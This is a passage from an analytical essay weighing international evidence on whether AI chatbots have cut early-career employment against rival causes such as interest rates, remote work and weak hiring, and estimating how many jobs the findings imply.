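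Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and clerical work. Chatbots may help people enter work they haven't done before, or people in new jobs may find chatbots more useful. The first explanation would be good news for beginners, but the Danish data aren't enough to tell which is right.

### What the Danish comparison could miss

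A law firm might stop hiring trainees because its partners expect AI to draft contracts in two years, even if nobody at the firm uses a chatbot yet. If firms that encourage chatbot use and firms that don't are equally likely to do this, comparing them will show no effect, even though expectations about AI have reduced hiring at both. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem and mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest the same explanation for US firms that cut junior hiring before they advertised for AI specialists.

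The comparison is also between workplaces with more and less AI use, since employees at both kinds use chatbots. Where employers took no initiative, 41 percent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Encouragement alone raised those figures to 76 and 18 percent. If junior jobs disappear only once most of an office uses AI every day, an 11-point difference in daily use is probably too small to show the loss.

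Firms that use AI could also take business from rivals, which would then hire less. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers and found none. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5 percent of workers who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence about employed people, but the survey could not include people no firm had hired.

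Such problems affect most studies of AI adoption, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink discuss in their 2026 review, *AI and Labor Around the World*.

Even with these limits, the Danish result is more informative than the null results from the Current Population Survey, which could not rule out that employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts. Meng and Chen calculate that the largest job loss consistent with the Danish early-career estimate would equal only 34 to 36 percent of the time saved. The calculation assumes that only young workers lost jobs, and that workers who took up chatbots because their employers encouraged them save as much time as the average user.

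The Danish records end in December 2024, 17 months before Altman spoke. In the ADP sample, the early-career gap kept widening after December 2024. A null result for the first two years of chatbots can't show whether AI was affecting junior hiring by May 2026.

### Norway, Sweden and Finland

Norway has more recent data. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses monthly employer reports on all private-sector employees through February 2026, three months before Altman's interview. The study came out in June, after the interview.

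Among workers aged 21 to 60, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by 0.1 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, compared with 0.3 percent in the least exposed. In January 2025, growth since October 2022 had been 1.7 percentage points higher in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, but the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the change may be noise. The researchers update this comparison on a public website inspired by the Stanford dashboard.

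Young software developers are the usual example in articles about AI and junior jobs, but in Norway they were not typical of young workers in exposed occupations. Employment of developers aged 21 to 30 fell by about 18 percent relative to the population of that age, close to the fall of nearly 20 percent among developers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked all occupations by exposure, they found no decline for the 21 to 30 group. Employment in the most exposed quintile rose by 2 log points relative to the least exposed, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

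Hernæs and Kostøl then repeated the Stanford analysis with full-time workers aged 22 to 25 and got a very different result. The most and least exposed quintiles moved together until early 2025. A gap opened that spring and reached about 35 log points, or roughly 30 percent, by February 2026, larger than the American estimate.

This may be an early sign of the American pattern, but such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the result for the wider age group. Assuming people aged 22 to 25 make up two fifths of those aged 21 to 30, a 30 percent relative fall among them should reduce the whole group's employment by about 12 percent, unless the older members gained, but the estimate for the whole group was close to zero in early 2026. Part of the gap may therefore come from restricting the sample to full-time workers in a fixed set of firms.

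The null result for the wider group is also weaker than it looks. Employment in the most and least exposed occupations had diverged at least as much before ChatGPT as it did afterwards. Hernæs and Kostøl calculated that if later disturbances unrelated to AI were as large as the biggest earlier one, the estimate for the 21 to 30 group could be anything from a fall of 48 log points to a rise of 56. They call their result a relatively precise null, but that is true only if employment in the two sets of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI, and their own tests reject parallel movement in the earlier period.

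Sweden's results are closer to the American ones. Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) applied the Stanford method to Swedish employment records through June 2025. Hernæs and Kostøl report that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell 5.5 percent, while employment of the oldest workers rose 1.3 percent. The Swedish researchers attribute much of the decline to the central bank's interest rate increases, which began in April 2022.

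Researchers in Finland applied the same method and found no such effect. Their working paper, from the research institute ETLA, is titled *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied millions of British job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. The study compared firms as well as occupations, according to the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). After ChatGPT's release, employment and wages fell most in professional occupations and at high-paying firms, while lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025).

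Hernæs and Kostøl report a small average effect on employment. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.3 percent lower employment, mostly in junior and high-wage positions. If junior jobs were a fifth of all jobs and accounted for the whole loss, they would have fallen by 1.5 percent. That is much less than the 8 percent that Dominski and colleagues found among Americans under 30, though the two studies measure exposure differently.

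The British and American results also differ on which workers were affected. In the US household survey, the clearest decline was among young people without degrees, whereas in the UK it was in well-paid professional work. The data may explain some of this difference, because the British profiles come from Revelio Labs, whose LinkedIn data probably underrepresent call-centre and clerical workers.

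Klein Teeselink's study measures how exposed firms are to AI, not whether they use it. It therefore can't separate the effects of AI from those of other problems at firms that employ many professionals, whereas the Danish study can at least partly do so.

Altman spoke to an audience in Australia, where the evidence is about job displacement in general. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), published that month by the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, reviews research that includes new surveys of workers and firms in Australia and six other countries. The ILO concludes that large-scale displacement remains limited and that workers report saving a few percent of their working hours. This supports Altman if he meant job losses in general, but it provides little evidence about entry-level hiring.

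### How the countries compare

In the United States, employment has weakened among young workers in jobs exposed to AI but not among older workers in those jobs. The same pattern appears in some other countries but not all.

| Country | Workers compared | Result for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States (ADP sample) | Ages 22–25, to June 2026 | 19% below the level needed to keep pace |
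| Denmark | Early-career, to December 2024 | Down in several occupations, but no more at workplaces that encourage AI |
| Sweden | Ages 22–25, to June 2025 | Down 5.5%, while the oldest workers gained |
| Norway | Ages 21–30, to February 2026 | No decline relative to less exposed jobs |
| Norway | Ages 22–25, full-time, to February 2026 | No gap until early 2025, then a large one |
| Finland | Young workers | No effect found |
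| United Kingdom | All ages, to 2025 | Small average decline, mostly in junior and high-wage posts |

Differences in AI adoption don't explain these results well. Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish workers' use of chatbots as comparable to Americans'. Hernæs and Kostøl cite surveys in which 55 percent of Norwegian firms used AI in 2025, up from 24 percent two years earlier. A Microsoft report ranks Norway third in the world in AI use. If AI use alone determined how many junior jobs disappeared, Norway should have had a clear decline across its exposed occupations. Hernæs and Kostøl also cite Bick and colleagues, who found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries in either Europe or the United States.

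However, what people use AI for may matter more than how many use it. Hernæs and Kostøl ranked Norwegian occupations by how often Claude users hand over whole tasks, and found that the youngest workers in the top quintile began to fall behind in the second half of 2025. The average estimate for the period since ChatGPT's release is not statistically significant, but it points in the same direction as the ADP results.

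Employment protection could also affect how employers respond to AI. Where dismissing people is expensive, a company unsure what AI will be able to do has more reason to leave vacancies unfilled. According to Hernæs and Kostøl, a study of 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey found that AI exposure reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stricter. But the Nordic results don't follow this pattern. Early-career jobs declined in Denmark, where hiring and firing cost little, while Norway, with strong protection, had no decline in its broad comparison. Sweden and Finland have similar institutions but different results.

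Economic conditions complicate every comparison. Norway's central bank raised its interest rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5 percent by January 2024, so borrowing became more expensive just as chatbots spread. Technology companies in several countries were also cutting staff after the pandemic boom. Hernæs and Kostøl warn against treating differences between countries as differences in AI's effect, because each country's results may reflect a different mix of other causes.

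## Causes other than AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the US Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate increases in four decades. Technology companies were also ending a hiring boom at the time, and many office staff had been working from home since 2020. These other changes affected office jobs more than most manual ones, so differences between occupations with high and low AI exposure reflect them as well as any effect of AI.

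One way to separate the causes is to compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in another respect, such as how easily people can do them from home. If remote work were the cause, the employment gap between them should disappear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this test for several rival causes in August 2026. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

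| What the comparison holds constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and graduates together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

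The margin of error is about 7 points in the first row and 11 to 15 points in the last. Only the share of graduates makes much difference. But a test like this can rule out another cause only if the researchers have a good measure of it, which is doubtful for interest rates in particular.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, so companies hire less. *Looking for the Ladder*, a January 2026 paper by Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that this explains most of what the Stanford researchers had found. Google sells AI and benefits if people don't blame AI for unemployment, but anyone can check the dates the argument relies on.

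Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Employment fell later because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. By June 2023, almost half of the employment decline that the Stanford study reported for young software developers and customer service workers had already happened. By then, companies had been able to build ChatGPT into their own software for only three months, and OpenAI didn't release a version with data protection for businesses until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months, according to the Census Bureau.

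The timing makes it very unlikely that AI caused most of the early losses. In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attributed at least part of the decline before 2024 to factors other than AI.

They disagree about whether those factors include interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital. The Stanford researchers used estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes, and found that exposed occupations were on average less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and has little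 AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity changes the gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

This result is weaker than it looks because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. Higher rates in 2022 may have hurt software companies that depended on investors' money, and a measure based largely on builders and factories would not capture that. Meng and Chen tried a different measure, but it predicted poorly and even in the wrong direction, so they conclude that they can't rule out an effect of interest rates.

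Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* has the most useful estimate because it tracks what happened to each industry after unexpected changes in Federal Reserve policy. Industries with high AI exposure were not particularly sensitive to these changes. Even so, *You're (not) Hired* calculates that policy changes through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. Interest rates would explain at most 3 percentage points of the 12 percent decline in the most exposed industries if the same share applies there, and they don't explain why hiring dropped so abruptly.

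Interest rates also stopped rising and then fell, while the gap in the ADP sample continued to widen. Firms may respond to high rates with a delay, but a delay of three years or more is hard to believe because graduate hiring is so easy to change.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

AI-exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic because people could do many of them from home. Some of the later decline may have just undone those gains. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues present the most detailed evidence for this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which they posted in January 2026 and revised in October.

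One study used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of each occupation's workers who were claiming benefits. This share is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in the occupations highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, narrowed sharply from early 2022, and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. But claims from exposed workers rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off after it, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were putting more and more of them out of work.

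Frank and colleagues also found that the exposed workers' advantage shrank as the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate. When their model leaves out interest rates, ChatGPT's release seems to have a large effect on exposed occupations, but that effect disappears when they include rates. A researcher could therefore easily mistake one cause for the other. The result doesn't establish that interest rates were responsible, because rates and AI use both rose after 2022 and data from one country can't separate their effects well.

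Because unemployment claims exclude most first-time job seekers, Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared the classes of 2021 and 2022 with those of 2013 to 2020 over the same months after graduation. The two later classes got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI.

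Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same early weakness in payroll records, but they also measured how much of the later decline it could explain. Between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points:

30 = 13 (undoing the pandemic gain) + 17 (falling below the old level)

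By November 2022, exposed occupations had lost all of their pandemic gain. If the decline had been only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

The calculation has a weakness, because exposed jobs gained in 2020 partly through a larger fall in hiring for jobs that people had to do in person. When in-person employers recovered, exposed jobs lost their relative advantage even if office employers hadn't cut anyone. Office employers who hired too many people in 2021 and early 2022 could therefore still have had a surplus in November 2022, when the relative measure was back to normal. A firm with too many 24-year-olds in 2022 has plenty of experienced 27-year-olds in 2025 and needs fewer beginners. This could explain some of the further 17 points, but it becomes less plausible each year as those workers move on.

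Technology companies had the best-known hiring boom, so leaving them out is a useful check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations, and becomes only slightly smaller when they exclude technology companies.

A change in US tax law might also have reduced the hiring of young programmers. For the 2022 to 2024 tax years, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it immediately. This made developers more expensive to employ in the short run. Frank and colleagues mention this explanation only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the change's effect on employment. It also can't explain why young customer service workers lost ground.

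### Remote work

Managers can correct a new employee's mistakes as they happen more easily in person than over video. Remote work may therefore make beginners slower to learn and more expensive to supervise, while experienced staff need less help. In *The Broken Ladder* (May 2026), Lambert and Schindler argue that this has reduced junior hiring and that many studies have attributed the decline to AI.

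The study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Firms hired fewer juniors and more senior staff. The fall in Australia is relevant to Altman's audience there, though it doesn't by itself show what caused it.

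Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by the share of an occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week away from the office, and AI exposure by the Eloundou ratings. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. Considered separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either measure predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. For remote work, that increase is roughly the difference between carpenters and financial analysts. When they include both measures in the same regression, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI exposure shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

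Because the two measures overlap so much, the result depends on the minority of occupations that rank high on one and lower on the other. The table gives examples from both research teams.

| | Suited to remote work | Not suited to remote work |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure | Software developers, accountants | Bank tellers, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks |
| Lower AI exposure | Lawyers, sales managers, family therapists | Electricians, cleaners |

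The AI and remote-work explanations both predict fewer young software developers and no similar fall among electricians. Their predictions differ for bank tellers, whom AI should affect more, and for family therapists, whom remote work should affect more. Lambert and Schindler leave out community and social service occupations, which include therapists, as well as education and a few other groups, so they have fewer occupations for which the predictions differ.

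Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and reached a different conclusion. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work narrowed the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

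Lambert and Schindler define juniors by Revelio's seniority levels and use data from online profiles, while the Stanford researchers define them by age and use ADP's payroll files. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters, so the dispute remains open. Payroll records are probably the better source for bank tellers and clerks, because LinkedIn covers such workers poorly.

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms directly, without ranking occupations. Among matched firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025 than those that hadn't. This is more convincing than the occupation results, but they had no comparable measure of which firms use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative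 AI. If so, some of the apparent effect of remote work could be an effect of AI.

Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that remote work separated routine junior tasks from the rest of office life and put them in a form that software can handle. A junior analyst who receives instructions by message and returns a spreadsheet is easier to replace than one who spends the day in meetings. If Deming is right, AI would have had less effect without remote work, so it makes little sense to divide the decline between the two.

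Six days after Altman's interview, economists at the New York Fed and two universities published *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), which estimated that remote work can explain 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Among those in occupations that can be done remotely, the unemployment rate rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, according to Fortune (2026). AI exposure didn't explain why unemployment rose more in these occupations than in others. The data end in 2024, before much of the widening in the ADP sample. Harrington said the story "could really change over the next few years", according to Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026).

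Timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation, because most offices adopted remote work in 2020 but the junior share of hires didn't begin its lasting fall until 2022. Companies may have needed time to discover that remote beginners were learning slowly, and labour was so scarce in 2021 that they may have hired beginners anyway. Both reasons for the delay are reasonable, but neither fixes its length, which makes the remote work explanation hard to test, like the interest rate explanation.

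### Education

Of the factors in the Stanford tests, only the share of graduates greatly reduces the gap, from about 18 points to 9. The 9-point estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6.

The researchers compare exposed and less exposed occupations that employ similar shares of graduates. If the gap is smaller in this comparison, some of it must have come from the difference between graduate and non-graduate work. There are two opposite ways to interpret this.

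Graduates may be having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. Students who spent part of their education online during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have become more reluctant to hire them. Occupations with many graduates would then have lost young workers even without AI. Because those occupations also tend to be highly exposed to AI, the simple comparison would make the loss look like an effect of AI. Education would be a confounder, and the 9-point estimate would be closer to the truth.

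But language models may replace the codified knowledge that colleges teach. If they do, a high share of graduates is one sign that an occupation is vulnerable to AI. Holding that share constant would then remove part of the effect being measured, so the 18-point estimate would be the better one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Other evidence partly supports each interpretation. Graduates' difficulties can't easily explain why the gap is wider in occupations where few workers have degrees. But in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell even in the less exposed ones. The shortfall that Frank and colleagues found in well-paid first jobs also suggests a broader problem for graduates.

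Frank and colleagues tested the idea about codified knowledge more directly, by comparing the learning objectives in three million syllabuses with the tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of those tasks found their first jobs slightly faster than other graduates, which counts against the idea that AI had made this knowledge less valuable. But the pay advantage of starting in an occupation highly exposed to AI shrank by about 70 percent after the release, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for beginners there. Both results are only associations, and students who choose technical courses may differ from others in ways that help them find work.

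The comparison also lacks lightly exposed equivalents of accountants or software developers, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile. This is why the estimates become so imprecise, and more years of the same data won't solve the problem.

### Few hires and few dismissals

The US job market has been unusual since 2023, with few layoffs and little hiring. William Rodgers of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Alice Kassens of Roanoke College describe this "low-hire, low-fire" market in *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, published by the St. Louis Fed in June 2026. Such a market is hardest on newcomers, and between April 2023 and December 2025 the share of new college graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points.

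Even if employers cut hiring equally at every level of seniority, young workers' employment would fall most. Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate this with an occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year, last year's 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. The group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, but every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. The stability of older workers' employment in the Stanford study is therefore evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but not against a general hiring freeze in them.

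Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with two results that suggest employers reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations by more than a general slowdown would explain. First, a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree. A general freeze should cause less of a gap there, because people enter exposed and less exposed jobs of this kind at more similar ages. Second, a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that group is small and its numbers are erratic.

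Two studies of Lightcast job postings reached different results on whether employers turned away from beginners in particular. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of postings asking for three years' experience or less fell more in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's seniority labels, which the company infers from job titles and descriptions, while Lambert and Schindler used the years of experience that employers request. The results may differ because employers are asking for more experience without changing job titles.

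In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens also estimated how much five factors contributed to young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025. The table shows their results for recent graduates' unemployment rate.

| Factor | Predicted change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer job openings overall | +2.20 |
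| More openings for jobs that need AI skills | +1.68 |
| Shrinking manufacturing employment | −1.60 |
| Change in the foreign-born population | −0.11 |
| Change in women's federal employment | +0.01 |
| All five | +2.18 |
| Actual change | +1.98 |

They conclude that the business cycle mattered most and AI mattered less. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among all 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills.

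But these figures are weak evidence. A shrinking manufacturing sector is unlikely to have helped graduates find work, so the −1.60 probably reflects other trends from the same period. The AI measure counts job postings that ask for skills such as machine learning, not jobs that AI has replaced. More importantly, Rodgers and Kassens treat a fall in job openings as a sign of the business cycle, but openings also fall when employers decide not to fill junior jobs because of AI. Their method would therefore attribute part of AI's effect to the business cycle.

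Earlier recessions offer another test, because generative AI can't have caused any gap that appeared then. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to industries in the years around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The table shows changes in employment, in log points, for the same 21 states in each period.

| | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–09 and aftermath | Up to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
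| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| How far exposed young workers fell behind | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row is nearly the same in all three periods. Young workers in these industries evidently lose ground in bad times with or without chatbots, so a gap of this size is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

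In both earlier periods in the table, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas recently their employment has held steady or grown. Meng and Chen also examined 30 three-year periods outside the 2008–09 recession, and the comparable figure mostly fell between −8 and +8 log points. Young workers in exposed industries have thus had losses typical of a recession without a recession. The low-hire, low-fire explanation fits this, but it doesn't explain why employers are so reluctant to hire when the economy is growing. The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* favours this explanation over AI, but concedes that "this is not a normal business cycle".

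### Where the explanations make different predictions

All the rival causes can produce a gap between exposed and less exposed young workers, so the gap alone is not enough to tell them apart. The payroll records also show that the gap is largely confined to the young, is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was still widening in 2026.

| Explanation | Mainly young workers | Mainly automating uses | Still widening in 2026 |
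|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Yes, through less hiring | No | Only with a long delay |
| End of the pandemic boom | Yes, through less hiring | No | Only if firms still have surplus staff |
| Remote work | Yes | No | Only if firms are still adjusting |
| Pandemic-era education | Yes | No | Yes, while affected students graduate |
| General lack of hiring | Yes | No | Yes, while hiring stays low |
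| AI | Yes, if it replaces beginners' knowledge | Yes | Yes, as the tools improve and spread |

The concentration among young workers is therefore only weak evidence that AI is the cause. The gap's continued widening is evidence against interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom as causes, and Meng and Chen's analysis of the Current Population Survey now adds modest support for that widening. Young workers in exposed occupations had fallen behind by a statistically insignificant 2 log points between ChatGPT's release and June 2025, but by about 13 from July 2025 to September 2026. The later figure falls to 2 and is no longer significant when Meng and Chen give every occupation in each state equal weight. A general lack of hiring, perhaps combined with remote work or weaker schooling, could still explain both the concentration among the young and the widening gap.

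AI is the only one of these causes that would clearly concentrate the decline in jobs where AI is used to automate work, and this is the best reason to think it has contributed. But the evidence for that concentration comes mainly from the ADP sample. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but its margin of error includes zero. The Stanford regression on automation also doesn't hold remote work or the share of graduates constant, so its result could reflect some other feature of jobs such as customer service. If AI were reducing early-career employment, we would also expect a larger fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but in Denmark employment had fallen no further at those workplaces than at others by the end of 2024.

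## How many jobs the estimates amount to

Altman gave no figures, and most of the studies report percentages, which don't show whether the missing jobs number in the thousands or the millions. Converting the percentages into numbers of jobs requires an estimate of how many young people held exposed jobs when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The conversions below are rough illustrations, not published estimates.

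### From percentages to jobs

Standard US employment tables use age bands such as 20 to 24 and 25 to 34, so they give no total for ages 22 to 25. About 17 million Americans were that age in late 2022. Assuming roughly seven in ten of them had a job, there were about 12 million early-career workers. Each million more or fewer would change the results by about 8 percent.

The next step is the share of them in the two most exposed quintiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 57 percent in the ADP sample, but that sample contains too many office workers. In the American Community Survey (ACS), averaging the shares for young women and young men gives about 37.5 percent:

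12 million × 0.375 = 4.5 million exposed early-career jobs

The table applies the main estimates to this base and shows how much larger the results would be with ADP's share. All figures are rounded to the nearest 50,000.

| Estimate | Percent of starting jobs | Jobs, national share | Jobs, ADP's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in exposed jobs, ADP, to June 2026 | 11% | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Shortfall against less exposed jobs, ADP, to June 2026 | 21% | 950,000 | 1,450,000 |
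| Shortfall against less exposed jobs, ACS, 2022 to 2024 | 2.2% | 100,000 | – |

The 21 percent in the second row is the same shortfall as the 19 percent in the Stanford headline, but expressed as a share of the jobs that existed at the start.

The ACS figure is far smaller, partly because it covers only 2022 to 2024. Over those two years, the ADP sample would imply a shortfall of about 600,000 jobs, still six times the ACS figure. If the national gap has since widened in the same proportion as ADP's, the ACS shortfall would have grown to about 150,000 by mid-2026. The ACS estimate for 2022 to 2024 also has a wide margin of error, from a shortfall of about 250,000 jobs to a gain of 50,000.

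The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, which employ about 22 percent of young workers, or 2.6 million people. In the ACS, early-career employment in that sector's most exposed occupations fell by 8 percent between 2022 and 2024. If half of the 2.6 million worked in those occupations, about 105,000 jobs disappeared, and even if all of them did, the loss was about 210,000. These are probably the jobs most people mean by entry-level white-collar work, and the figure is an actual fall in employment rather than a shortfall.

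In the latest version of the Stanford study available when Altman spoke, the estimated fall in the most exposed occupations was only 6 percent, or 270,000 jobs on the same base of 4.5 million.

### Why the shortfall is not a count of jobs AI destroyed

The 950,000 figure is too high if some people who couldn't find exposed jobs took less exposed ones. If all 500,000 people missing from exposed jobs did so, less exposed employment would have grown by only about 3 percent without them, from 7.5 million to 7.75 million. At that rate, exposed jobs would have reached 4.65 million instead of falling to 4.0 million, so the shortfall would be 650,000.

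The ADP sample might also miss young people hired by employers outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention new businesses in particular, because applications to start one have been well above their pre-pandemic level. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people, so new technology companies, at least, are unlikely to have hired most of the missing young workers.

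Other causes also account for part of the gap. With interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates held constant, the gap shrank to 8 points in one group of firms and 5 in the other. Applied to 4.5 million jobs, those estimates come to about 360,000 and 230,000 jobs. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both may leave out part of AI's effect.

The shortfall could also understate the loss, because it leaves out beginners younger than 22 or older than 25, and AI might have reduced hiring in the comparison jobs as well. I would not put much weight on any single number. The evidence is compatible with a national loss of anywhere from around 100,000 to several hundred thousand early-career jobs, and AI's share of that loss is unknown.

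### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, gives a much larger figure. Its main finding, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, published the report with RAISE US, an organisation that helps states and employers prepare workers for AI.

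The calculation extends the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment was exactly on trend in April 2023, the other 800,000 missing jobs are those that would have been added since then had the trend continued.

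The shortfall depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. The table shows the shortfall if that growth had been slightly faster or slower than the 2005 to 2019 trend over roughly seven years.

| Annual growth compared with the 2005–19 path | Expected jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points faster | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
| The same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
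| 0.25 points slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 0.5 points slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| 0.65 points slower | 31.9 million | None |

There are good reasons to expect a different trend after 2019. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession and a very long recovery, and the large generation born after the Second World War has been retiring since then. A difference of half a point a year would be unremarkable and would remove about three quarters of the shortfall. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it does depend on starting in April 2023, soon after the pandemic hiring boom.

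The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the payroll records. A job total can't establish this, because layoffs and unfilled vacancies reduce it in the same way. It also can't identify AI as the cause. The subtitle of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers", but Irwin and Brown report that the researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

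The 1.5 million covers white-collar workers of all ages, so it isn't a count of entry-level jobs. The researchers' evidence on beginners comes from job advertisements. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the economy, the share hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of postings in those industries, they would now make up between 18.4 and 19.4 percent, a modest shift towards experienced workers. The share doesn't show how many junior jobs employers advertised, because the total number of postings also changes.

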